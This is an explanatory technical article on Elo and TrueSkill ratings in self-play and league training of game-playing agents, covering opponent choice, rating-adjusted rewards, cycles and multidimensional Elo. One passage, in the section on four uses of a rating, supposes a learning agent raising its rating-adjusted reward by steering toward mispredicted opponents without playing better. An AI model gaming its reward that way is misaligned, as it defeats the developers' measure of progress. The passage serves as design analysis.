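# Elo and TrueSkill ratings in self-play league training: choosing opponents and weighting results

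## Self-play, leagues and opponents of unequal strength

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against itself or saved copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about its StarCraft II system, traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992, through Go, chess and shogi to modern video games. League training extends the idea to a group of programs, some still learning and some frozen at an earlier stage, which play against one another. In both methods, a program meets opponents of very different strength, so its developers need a rule for choosing opponents and a way to judge how much a win over each should count. They often use rating systems for both, which summarize a player's results in one or two numbers. Elo, which comes from chess, gives each player a single number. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and records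 how uncertain that estimate is.

### Learning from wins and losses

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The program, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in the current situation. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. In a competitive game the obvious reward is the result. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. They also added some rewards for following human strategies. An agent takes thousands of actions in a game, so a single result carries little information about any one of them, and training needs a great many games.

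Self-play provides the opponents for those games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one policy can play both sides of a symmetric two-player game if the program rearranges the input to show the position from each player's perspective. Any standard single-agent training method will then work.

A win rate means little without knowing how strong the opponents were, since winning 70% of games against grandmasters takes much more skill than winning 70% against beginners. The opponent's strength also affects how much an agent can learn from a game. If an agent already beats an opponent 99 times in 100, almost any small change to its policy leaves that win rate about the same, so training gets very little information about which changes help. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains this with Elo's model, in which the win probability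 is an S-shaped function of the difference between two ratings. When the difference is large, the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient used to update the policy is close to zero. The same happens when the opponent is far stronger than the agent. Self-play mostly avoids both problems because the opponent is always about as good as the agent.

### How self-play can go in circles

According to Balduzzi and colleagues, self-play assumes that local improvement implies global improvement, so a new version that beats the last one should also beat all the versions before that. This holds in what they call a transitive game, where a rating function f exists such that the outcome between any two agents v and w is f(v) − f(w). In such a game, f determines which agent is better, and beating an opponent stronger than the last one is progress.

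Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example in which no such function exists. If an agent that always plays rock trains against a copy of itself, the best reply is paper, which wins every game. The best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. Each version always beats its predecessor, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. DeepMind compares this to an agent chasing its tail and attributes it to forgetting, in which the agent improves against its current opponent and loses the ability to beat an older one. A neural network changes less at each step than this toy agent, but training still pushes it toward the best reply to its current opponent.

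Such a pattern, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, is called intransitivity. It makes a player's win rate depend on the mix of opponents as well as on the player. If a draw counts as half a win, an agent that always plays paper scores 85% against a pool of eight rock players, one paper player and one scissors player. It scores 15% against eight scissors players, one rock player and one paper player. The agent is the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to ask which figure is its true strength.

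How often cycles arise depends on the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play has been proven to converge in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and both see everything, but in games with hidden information, such as poker, it can oscillate and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say that cycles occur mainly in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, including StarCraft. They add that most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. This is why a single rating can summarize some pairings well and others badly in the same game.

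### Training against the average of the past

The classic remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses a best response (the strategy that scores highest) to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, rather than to the opponent's latest strategy. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time.

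Under the new rule, the example again starts with a rock player, and each new player is the best response to an even mix of all earlier ones. Ties go to the move that was not just played. The sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, followed by three more rocks and three more papers. After these twelve players, the pool holds four rocks, five papers and three scissors. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the best counter to that mix earns only one twelfth of a point per game, compared with a full point against the single rock player at the start.

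The agents still cycle, but their average converges. The newest agent on its own is as exploitable as before. The twelfth, for example, plays only paper, so scissors always beats it. Fictitious play therefore requires keeping the average in some form, not just the last agent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also notes that the number of rounds needed to converge can grow exponentially.

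Fictitious self-play applies the idea to learning agents, with reinforcement learning in place of an exact best response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) gave each agent two neural networks. One learned an approximate best response to the other agents' past behaviour, and the other approximated the agent's average strategy by learning to imitate its own past best responses. In Leduc Hold'em, a miniature form of poker with six cards, their method approached a Nash equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. Their method also diverged when they replaced the memory that sampled an agent's behaviour over its whole history with one that held only a recent window. This is decent evidence that the method needed the older behaviour to approach equilibrium, at least in a game this small.

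Later systems often use a simpler version that draws opponents at random from saved copies of the agent, which approximates the average without a second network. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a compromise called δ-uniform self-play, which draws only from the more recent part of the history. Setting δ = 0 includes the whole past, and δ = 1 includes only the latest copy.

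Sampling past copies evenly brings back the problem of unequal strength, because most old copies are weak. Vinyals and colleagues observed that fictitious self-play wastes many games on players that the agent already beats almost every time. They instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which samples past players with a probability that depends on the agent's win rate against them.

### The parts of a league

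DeepMind reports that its researchers turned to the league because even fictitious self-play was insufficient to produce strong agents in StarCraft II. A league is a growing set of learning agents and frozen players that serve as one another's opponents. A frozen player is a saved copy of an agent whose parameters (network weights) no longer change. Learning agents occasionally add frozen copies of themselves to the league and continue training. Matchmaking is the rule that decides which opponent an agent plays next.

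The learning agents have different roles. Main agents, which the developers intend to use in the end, train to beat every other player. Exploiters train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and need not be very good at anything else. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a human player practise by exposing the player's flaws, even if their own results against everyone else suffer.

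The payoff matrix is the table of estimated win rates for every pair of players. The example below uses invented figures for a league of three. Each row gives a player's win rate against the player in each column.

| | New main agent | Old main agent (frozen) | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New main agent | – | 80% | 30% |
| Old main agent (frozen) | 20% | – | 75% |
| Exploiter | 70% | 25% | – |

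The new agent usually beats the old one, the old one usually beats the exploiter, and the exploiter usually beats the new agent. A single rating per player cannot represent this cycle. If every pair has played equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put the new agent slightly ahead of the other two, which are level. These ratings predict that the new agent wins 55% of its games against each of them, but it actually wins 80% against the old agent and 30% against the exploiter.

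Real leagues contain many such cycles. Vinyals and colleagues searched AlphaStar's payoff matrix for rock-paper-scissors triples in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 that involved main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. In that league, a single number per player therefore described the main agents fairly well but described the exploiters poorly, since they were trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

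### Four uses of a rating

Developers can use a rating in four ways, and a good deal turns on which of them is meant.

The most familiar use of ratings in self-play is measuring progress. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tracked the TrueSkill rating of their agent, OpenAI Five, over ten months of training. Such a rating does not directly affect what the agent learns, but it can do so indirectly when people act on it. The same team used TrueSkill to compare batch sizes and other training settings.

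Ratings can also be used to choose opponents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena. They favoured matches between players with similar Elo scores, so that the result was uncertain enough to be worth learning from.

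Jaderberg and colleagues also used the same Elo scores to help decide which agents to keep. They ran the ordinary learning inside an outer loop called population-based training, which replaces weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. They used the scores to estimate which of two agents would win, and the weaker agent's entire policy could then be replaced.

Finally, the reward itself can depend on the opponent's rating as well as on the result. One simple form of this rating-adjusted reward counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then subtracts the expected score, which is the result the rating system predicts. An agent with a predicted win rate of 90% would then earn 0.1 for winning and −0.9 for losing. None of the three projects just described used a rating-adjusted reward. AlphaStar received the same reward for a win against any opponent, the capture-the-flag agents learned from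 points for events within the game, and OpenAI Five learned from the result together with signals such as characters dying and resources collected.

These uses are easy to confuse, partly because one rating can serve several of them at once, as Elo did for Jaderberg and colleagues. Confusion can also arise when a project reports one measure but chooses opponents with another. Berner and colleagues plotted OpenAI Five's TrueSkill rating but used a separate quality score to choose its opponents, and AlphaStar's developers published Elo ratings but based their matchmaking on win rates from the payoff matrix. In the general scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the choice of opponents depends directly on a measure of performance, which may be an Elo rating or a payoff table, so measuring and matchmaking look like a single step.

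The distinction matters because an error that is harmless in one use can be harmful in another. In the imaginary league, Elo predicts that the new main agent will win 55% of its games against each of the other two agents. This error does little harm on a progress chart, because the chart ranks the new agent first and it is the strongest on average.

The old copy and the exploiter have the same rating, so matchmaking based only on ratings will pair the new agent with each of them equally often, although the new agent has far more to learn from the exploiter. An outer loop that deletes low-rated players would be as likely to delete the exploiter as the old copy, even though the exploiter is the only player that beats the new agent.

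When the expected score is subtracted from the reward, the error in that score makes some opponents more rewarding than others. The new agent averages a reward of 0.25 per game against the old copy and -0.25 per game against the exploiter. If it could influence whom it met, it could raise its reward by meeting the old copy more often, without playing any better.

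## How Elo and TrueSkill estimate skill, and what they assume

Elo and TrueSkill both estimate skill from game results alone. Each predicts a game's result from the two players' ratings, then adjusts those ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the actual result was.

### Elo's expected score

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, who introduced the newer system in *TrueSkill*, write that Arpad Elo developed his method for chess in 1959 and that the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Most versions of Elo in use today rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds that A beats B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A has a 75% chance of winning.

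Elo ratings put strength on a logarithmic scale, where every 400 points multiply it by ten. If d is A's rating minus B's, the odds in A's favour are 10^(d/400) to 1. Converting those odds to a probability gives A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead.

Elo's original model was slightly different. It assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around a fixed skill, following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and that the player who performs better in a game wins it. The two versions give nearly the same predictions for close opponents. If performances have a standard deviation of 200 points, the Gaussian version also predicts 76% for a 200-point lead. For a 600-point lead, the logistic formula above predicts that the weaker player wins one game in 33,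 while the Gaussian version predicts one in 59. Herbrich and colleagues report that most current versions use the logistic curve because its supporters argue that it fits chess results better. It may or may not also fit games between a trained agent and its much older copies, where the skill gap is often large enough for the two curves to differ.

### Elo's update

After each game, Elo replaces a player's rating R with

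R + K(S − E)

where S is the player's actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) and K sets the size of the correction. Suppose K is 32 and one player leads by 200 points. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so it gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points for a win and loses 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points for a defeat. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

If the favourite wins 76% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average. If it wins 85% of the time, it gains about 2.9 points per game on average, which widens the gap until the prediction matches the results.

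The update also has a reading in terms of machine learning. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, derive it as online gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each new observation in the direction that reduces its error. The error here is the log loss of the prediction:

−S ln E − (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

In the example, this loss is 0.27 if the favourite wins and 1.43 if it loses, so confidence raises the loss much more when the prediction is wrong than it lowers it when the prediction is right. Differentiating the loss with respect to the player's rating gives −(ln 10/400)(S − E). A gradient descent step therefore adds a multiple of S − E to the rating, and K is the step size multiplied by ln 10/400.

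Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues use this derivation to prove that Elo ratings updated on the pooled results of many games stop changing exactly when each player's total predicted score against all its opponents equals its total actual score. Predictions for individual pairings can still be wrong. In the previous section's imaginary league, the predicted 55% matches the new main agent's average but is wrong for both pairings.

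Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, use the same derivation to bound Elo's average loss. For N players and T games, and with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, this loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T). The bound holds even if the results did not come from a Bradley–Terry model. However, it compares Elo only with other sets of one-number ratings, all of which may predict badly in a game full of cycles.

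K is usually fixed, typically between 10 and 40. A large K makes ratings noisy. At K = 32, every decisive game between equally rated players moves each rating by 16 points. A small K makes ratings slow to follow an improving player. If a learning agent gains one point of true strength per game against fixed opponents of about its own level, its rating trails its strength by about 22 points at K = 32 and about 43 points at K = 16.

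### TrueSkill's model of a game

Elo uses the same K for a player with five games as for one with five thousand, unless an organiser adds a rule for newcomers. TrueSkill makes larger corrections to a player's rating when its skill estimate for that player is more uncertain.

Like Elo, TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies around their skill, but it also models uncertainty about the skill itself. Each player's skill has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a game, the player's performance varies around that skill with standard deviation β, which is the same for everyone. The game is a draw if the two performances are within a draw margin ε of each other. Otherwise, the player with the higher performance wins. Herbrich and colleagues set ε from the share of games that end in draws.

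TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, which lets it estimate individual skill from team results. Microsoft Research, which developed the system for Xbox Live, notes that it cannot tell two players apart if they always play on the same team. If one policy controls a whole team, a league can avoid the problem by treating the team as a single player.

On Xbox Live, a new player started with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, so their skill could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 50. The designers set β to half the initial σ, or 4.17. When both players' skills are known almost exactly, a lead of one β gives a 76% chance of winning, the same as a 200-point lead in Elo.

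After a game, TrueSkill applies Bayes' rule: it reweights each possible skill by how well that skill would explain the result. The new distribution is not exactly Gaussian, so the system replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For two players and no draws, this procedure reduces to a short set of formulas, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out for the winner. With 1 for the winner and 2 for the loser, let

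c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂² and t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c

The winner's mean rises by (σ₁²/c) × v(t), and the loser's falls by (σ₂²/c) × v(t). Each player's variance σ² shrinks to 1 − (σ²/c²) × w(t) times its previous value.

The function v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) measures how surprising the result is, where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. It is 0.80 when the players' means are equal, 0.06 when the winner's mean was higher by 2c, and 2.4 when the winner's mean was lower by 2c. The function w(t) = v(t) × (v(t) + t) determines how much uncertainty the result removes.

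When two new players meet, c² = 2 × 17.4 + 2 × 69.4 = 173.6, so c = 13.2. Since t is 0, the winner's mean rises by (69.4/13.2) × 0.80 = 4.2, from 25 to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations drop from 8.33 to 7.19. The table compares this with a new player's win over an opponent whose skill is well established.

| Winner before (μ, σ) | Loser before (μ, σ) | Winner after (μ, σ) | Loser after (μ, σ) |
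|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 8.33 | 25, 8.33 | 29.2, 7.19 | 20.8, 7.19 |
| 25, 8.33 | 25, 1.00 | 30.4, 6.34 | 24.9, 1.00 |
| 25, 8.33 | 35, 1.00 | 35.2, 5.73 | 34.9, 1.00 |

A game against an established opponent gives more information about a new player's level than a game against another newcomer, so the new player's mean moves further. The established player's mean barely moves in either case. Unlike Elo's corrections, these do not cancel out. In the second row, the winner gains 5.4 points and the loser drops less than 0.1. This suits a league, where a new agent often plays frozen players with long records.

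If equally skilled players draw 10% of their games, the draw margin ε is 0.74. A win then requires a larger difference in performance, so the winner of the first game rises to 29.4 instead of 29.2. The model also assumes that the chance of a draw depends only on the skill gap between the players. Microsoft Research points out that this is wrong for chess, where professionals draw more often than beginners.

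### Ranking and matching players under uncertainty

Because TrueSkill gives each player two numbers, a developer has to decide how to rank players. Xbox Live displayed a conservative estimate, μ − 3σ, which is 0 for a new player. After the game in the table's second row, the newcomer has the higher mean, but its conservative estimate is 11.4, compared with 21.9 for the opponent it has just beaten. A player therefore has to do well over enough games to reach the top of the list.

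Ranking players by μ − 3σ can lower a player's rank after a win. Microsoft Research describes a player who won a race against three lower-ranked opponents and dropped about 50 places. TrueSkill slightly increases σ before every game to allow for changes in skill, and this win was so predictable that it provided too little information to reverse the increase. Because μ hardly changed, μ − 3σ fell. A main agent that mostly beat its oldest copies could drop in rank for the same reason.

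For matchmaking, Herbrich and colleagues score a possible pairing by the chance of a draw relative to the best possible chance, as the draw margin approaches zero:

√(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2c²))

The match-quality score is close to 1 for two well-established players of equal skill. It falls as their means move apart or as either player's uncertainty grows. A match between two newcomers scores only 0.45, because one of them may be far better than the other. A match between a newcomer and an established player with equal means scores 0.57, so the rule ranks it higher. Herbrich and colleagues add that matching players well and learning about their skills are compatible aims, since games with unpredictable results help with both. League training also aims to improve the agent, but the match-quality score doesn't account for what the agent could learn from an opponent.

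### How much better TrueSkill predicts

Herbrich and colleagues compared the two systems on thousands of games from the beta test of the shooter Halo 2. In one-on-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. TrueSkill was also slightly better in eight-player free-for-alls and large team games, and slightly worse in small team games.

A second test separated the two systems more clearly. It took the fifth of the games that each system rated as most evenly matched and used the other system to predict their results. In one-on-one games, Elo mispredicted 40.6% of TrueSkill's selection, while TrueSkill mispredicted 30.8% of Elo's. Many of the games Elo rated as even were therefore fairly predictable. This matters more for choosing opponents than for charting progress, although the evidence comes from TrueSkill's own designers and from games between human players.

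Tang and colleagues found that neither system was consistently better at predicting results. On records of human StarCraft games, Elo had an average log loss of 0.571 and TrueSkill 0.583 (lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693). On chess, TrueSkill did better, with 0.631 to Elo's 0.639. TrueSkill's clearest advantage is probably that it rates new players quickly. Microsoft Research estimates that it needs about 12 one-on-one games per player to find a skill level, and up to three times as many in unfavourable conditions.

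Glicko, Mark Glickman's earlier extension of Elo, has some of the same advantages. It gives each player a rating deviation, which measures uncertainty and grows while the player is inactive. A large deviation pulls predictions towards 50%. For example, a player with a 200-point lead over an opponent whose deviation is 350 has an expected score of about 68% instead of 76%. Glicko-2 adds a volatility parameter for how quickly skill can change, as *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) explains.

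*TrueSkill 2* (2018) uses information beyond the match result, including a player's experience, kills, tendency to quit, squad membership and skill in other game modes. Most of this concerns people playing online shooters and has little use in a league of agents that play one-on-one.

### What the ratings assume about players

All these systems assume that one number can represent an agent's skill. Whether this holds depends on how the agents' strategies interact, so both frozen and learning agents can violate it. AlphaStar's exploiters, with their millions of rock-paper-scissors cycles, are an obvious example.

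They also assume that rating gaps add up, which is a stronger condition than having no cycles. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, each gap is 200 Elo points, so A must lead C by 400 and win 91% of their games. If every better player instead beat every worse player exactly 60% of the time, the players would have a clear order, but no set of Elo ratings could reproduce their win rates.

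Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go, StarCraft and comparisons of language models. The model implies that only the difference between two players' ratings matters. In the main test, they estimated ratings from half of the games and checked whether the players' separate ratings helped to predict the other half. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, though for Hearthstone and the language models they needed a different test, designed to detect cycles.

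Elo still predicted well on most of them. In StarCraft, a separate win-rate estimate for every pair of players can represent any pattern of results, but its loss was 0.675, far worse than Elo's 0.571, because most pairs had too few games. With more data, a version of Elo with several numbers per player eventually predicted better than ordinary Elo on a dataset built from the payoff matrix of 888 AlphaStar agents. A league therefore has to choose between the errors of a simple model and the noise of a flexible one, and the right choice depends on how many games each pair has played.

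The assumption that skill is stable or drifts slowly holds for frozen players but fits learning agents badly. Winn recalls in *Allowing the skills to vary* that an early version of TrueSkill treated skill as fixed. When the team tried it with beta testers, some players' ratings stayed low even after they had improved a lot. Each game had reduced σ, so later results had less and less effect.

The remedy was the small increase in σ before every game. On Xbox Live, the standard deviation of this drift was one hundredth of the initial σ. With that setting and evenly matched opponents, σ eventually settles at about 0.8, and a win then raises the mean by less than 0.1. Microsoft Research therefore estimates that a substantial change in skill takes 50 to 100 games to show up in the rating. An agent in training may improve far faster than a person. It also usually improves, whereas the model treats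 gains and losses of skill as equally likely. Developers can raise the drift setting or give each new version of an agent its own rating. Separate ratings avoid mixing results from different policies but leave fewer games for each rating.

### What the ratings assume about games

The formulas assume that results are independent of one another, given the players' skills. Two frozen agents can violate this assumption if they always choose their most probable action in a game without chance, because every game from the same starting position is then identical. A hundred such games provide no more information than one, but TrueSkill reduces σ as if they were independent. Letting agents sample their actions or varying the starting positions helps.

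TrueSkill also treats players' starting skills as independent, but a frozen copy begins with exactly the skill of the agent it came from. Starting the copy at the default μ = 25 and σ = 8.33 therefore discards the information in that agent's rating. Near-identical copies also give their shared style of play extra weight in every other agent's rating.

Elo and TrueSkill also assume that the choice of pairings carries no information about the result beyond what the ratings already contain. Leagues deliberately violate this assumption when their matchmaking uses the payoff matrix to find opponents that an agent struggles against, because the agent will tend to score worse in those games than its rating predicts. The mix of opponents affects the ratings unless one number per player explains every win rate.

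In the imaginary league, the new main agent ranked first when every pairing was played equally often. The ranking changes if the win rates stay the same but, for every nine games the new agent plays against the exploiter, each of them plays the old copy once. The best-fitting Elo ratings then put the exploiter first and the new agent last, about 40 points below the old copy, which it beats 80% of the time.

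Human matchmaking is also far from random. Tang and colleagues find that stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents in seven of their eight datasets. They prove that Elo ranks players by average win rate when all pairings are equally likely, and they construct a case where skewed pairings produce the wrong order even with unlimited data.

Finally, enough games must connect the different parts of the pool. If two groups never play each other, their results don't constrain the skill gap between them. One of the main criticisms of TrueSkill listed in *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (Buckley, Chen and Knowles, 2014) is that its values are not comparable across leagues.

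One-sided games link players' ratings only weakly because each game gives little information about the gap between them. A hundred games between equal players estimate the Elo gap with a standard error of about 35 points. If one side wins 99% of the time, the same precision takes about 2,500 games. A league that stops playing its old copies because the main agent no longer learns from them therefore also weakens the link between its current and earlier ratings.

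### Choosing a zero point

Elo predicts results from rating differences alone, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues make the ratings sum to zero, which is mathematically convenient but shifts existing ratings as a league grows. If ten players average 0 and ten more join at −1,000, restoring the sum to zero raises each original player's rating by 500 points, although none has improved.

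An anchor is a player whose rating the developers hold fixed. Vinyals and colleagues set the rating of a bot built into StarCraft II to 0 and expressed AlphaStar's Elo ratings relative to it. Because the bot does not change, a rise relative to it can show progress even when every learning agent is improving at the same rate. If the pool contained only those agents and their ratings always summed to zero, the ratings would not show that progress.

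The anchor fixes the zero point but does not make distant ratings more certain. An agent rated 1,000 points above a bot should lose to it about once in 317 games, so direct games between them provide little evidence of the exact gap. Most of the evidence comes from a chain of intermediate players, and the estimated gap is right only if the gaps along that chain can be added together.

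## Mathematical results on where ratings mislead

Whether rating gaps add up along a chain of players depends on the win rates, and there is an exact test for it. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues state the test in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, because Elo assumes that these are proportional to the rating gap. If A beats B with probability p, the only Elo gap that predicts this win rate is

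400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

A 50% win rate corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 0 points, 75% to 191 and 90% to 382. Elo ratings can reproduce every win rate in a payoff matrix if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero.

### Cycles

If ratings reproduce the win rates, the three gaps are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A). They sum to zero because each rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if every triple sums to zero, rating A at 0 and every other player at its gap over A reproduces the win rates, because the gap of B over C then equals B's rating minus C's for any B and C.

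The imaginary league from the first section fails this test badly. The new main agent beats the old copy in 80% of games, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. The old copy beats the exploiter in 75% (191 points), and the exploiter beats the new agent in 70% (147 points). The three gaps sum to 579. The first two imply that the new agent leads the exploiter by 432 points and wins 92% of their games, but it wins 30%.

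Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to split any table of log-odds into a part that ratings can represent and a cyclic remainder. In the first part, each player's rating is its average log-odds against the whole pool, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. In the imaginary league, these ratings are +31 for the new agent, −17 for the old copy and −15 for the exploiter, so the largest gap is 48 points. The cyclic part adds or subtracts 193 points in every pairing, so the ratings leave out most of what decides a game in this league.

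Real programs can form such cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues took published results for eight Go programs, namely seven variants of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. One AlphaGo variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which suggests moves. These two and Zen formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
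|---|---|---|---|
| Value-net AlphaGo against policy-net AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-net AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value-net AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and this in a game without hidden information or simultaneous moves. (The last column belongs to a repair described below.)

### Copies of the same player

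Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score matches their actual total score. Both totals depend on who else is in the pool, so adding a second copy of one player can change the ratings of all the others.

This example is invented for illustration. Rock, Paper and Scissors each win their good match-up 90% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. With one of each, all three players have the same total score and the same rating. If a second Scissors player joins and wins half its games against the first, Rock's total becomes 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9, Paper's becomes 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and each Scissors player's becomes 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5.

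By symmetry, both Scissors players get a rating of 0, Rock gets some rating x and Paper gets −x. Rock's predicted scores must add up to 1.9. This happens at x = 72, where Elo predicts that Rock scores 0.60 against each Scissors player and about 0.70 against Paper, although Rock loses 90% of its games against Paper. With ten Scissors players, Rock's rating rises to about +257 and its predicted win rate against Paper rises to 95%.

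Rock has the best average record against this pool, but its rating depends on the pool as well as on Rock. This is easy to overlook in a league, which keeps adding frozen copies of its own agents. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that inflated ratings can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training, where an agent could survive because the pool contains many copies of a player it beats.

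### Skill that does not add up

Elo can also put players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives a family of three-player examples. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 50%, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3.

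If all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by their total score, which is 2γ for player 1 and 1 − γ + δ for player 2. It therefore ranks player 2 first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. For example, when player 1 wins 55% of its games, player 2 ranks first if it beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. Player 2 can't rank first if player 1 wins at least two thirds of its games.

If player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability γ = 55% each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ = 95%, the best-fitting ratings put player 2 about 77 points ahead of player 1 and predict that player 1 wins only 39% of their games. A league can easily produce this pattern. An agent that narrowly beats everyone, including the strongest opponents, may have a lower rating than one that loses to it but almost always beats the old copies.

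Copies of an agent make this kind of error worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent A that beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. With one copy of each, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the data now comes from the close matchups between A and B and between B and C. Adding the two small rating gaps from those matchups gives a small gap between A and C.

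### Who plays whom, and who is in the pool

The previous section showed that a skewed schedule could reverse the ranking of the imaginary league. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever a payoff matrix fails the zero-sum test for triples, at least two schedules give different final ratings from the same win rates.

The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players and no loops. Elo can then match the win rate of every pair that plays, and the rating gap between any other two players is the sum of the gaps along the only chain of pairings that links them. If the matrix fails the test, two chains between the same players have different sums, so the rating gap between those players depends on which chain the schedule includes.

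In the imaginary league, leaving out one pairing at a time is enough to put each of the three players on top. Setting the lowest rating to 0 gives:

| Pairing that never takes place | New main agent | Old main agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent against exploiter | 432 | 191 | 0 |
| New agent against old agent | 0 | 338 | 147 |
| Old agent against exploiter | 241 | 0 | 388 |

The ratings in each row predict two of the pairings perfectly but give the wrong favourite in the third. Someone who saw only the games that took place would have no reason to doubt the ratings.

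Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, exactly one set of ratings, up to a shared constant, has an expected change of zero, even in a game full of cycles. To prove that such ratings exist, they show that the average update pulls ratings back when they are very far from the centre. The update therefore maps a large enough ball of possible ratings into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves some point in the ball unchanged. Since these ratings exist whether or not the game suits Elo, settled ratings are no evidence that it does.

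The theorem covers only fixed schedules. Hamilton and colleagues cite other work in which ratings failed to converge when the choice of opponents depended on current ratings. League matchmaking often depends on earlier results, so ratings in a league may keep changing even if every player is frozen.

Recent reinforcement learning research offers a little direct evidence of this sensitivity. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained agents on five board games. They remark that in preliminary experiments, the Elo ratings of fixed agents could vary significantly when they changed the set of agents under evaluation. They give no figures, so the remark supports the claim that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is.

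For their published charts, Ota and colleagues fixed a baseline program at 1,000 and calculated each agent's Elo from its win rate against that program alone. An agent that wins 89% of the games gets a rating of 1,363. With a single opponent, no third player can affect the rating, but it also adds no information beyond the win rate.

### More numbers per player

The most direct repair is to describe each player with more than one number. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, keeps the rating r and adds an even number of further values. In the simplest version, each player has two extra numbers, a and b, and the predicted log-odds that player 1 beats player 2 are

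r₁ − r₂ + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂)

Each player's numbers a and b can be drawn as an arrow. The extra term favours player 1 if player 2's arrow points anticlockwise from player 1's, and player 2 if it points clockwise. Three arrows of length 1.59, set 120 degrees apart, reproduce a rock-paper-scissors game with 90% win rates and equal ratings for all three players. In the Go example, this version predicted the right favourite in every pairing. However, that comparison measures how closely each model fits the observed win rates, which gives a model with three numbers per player a built-in advantage.

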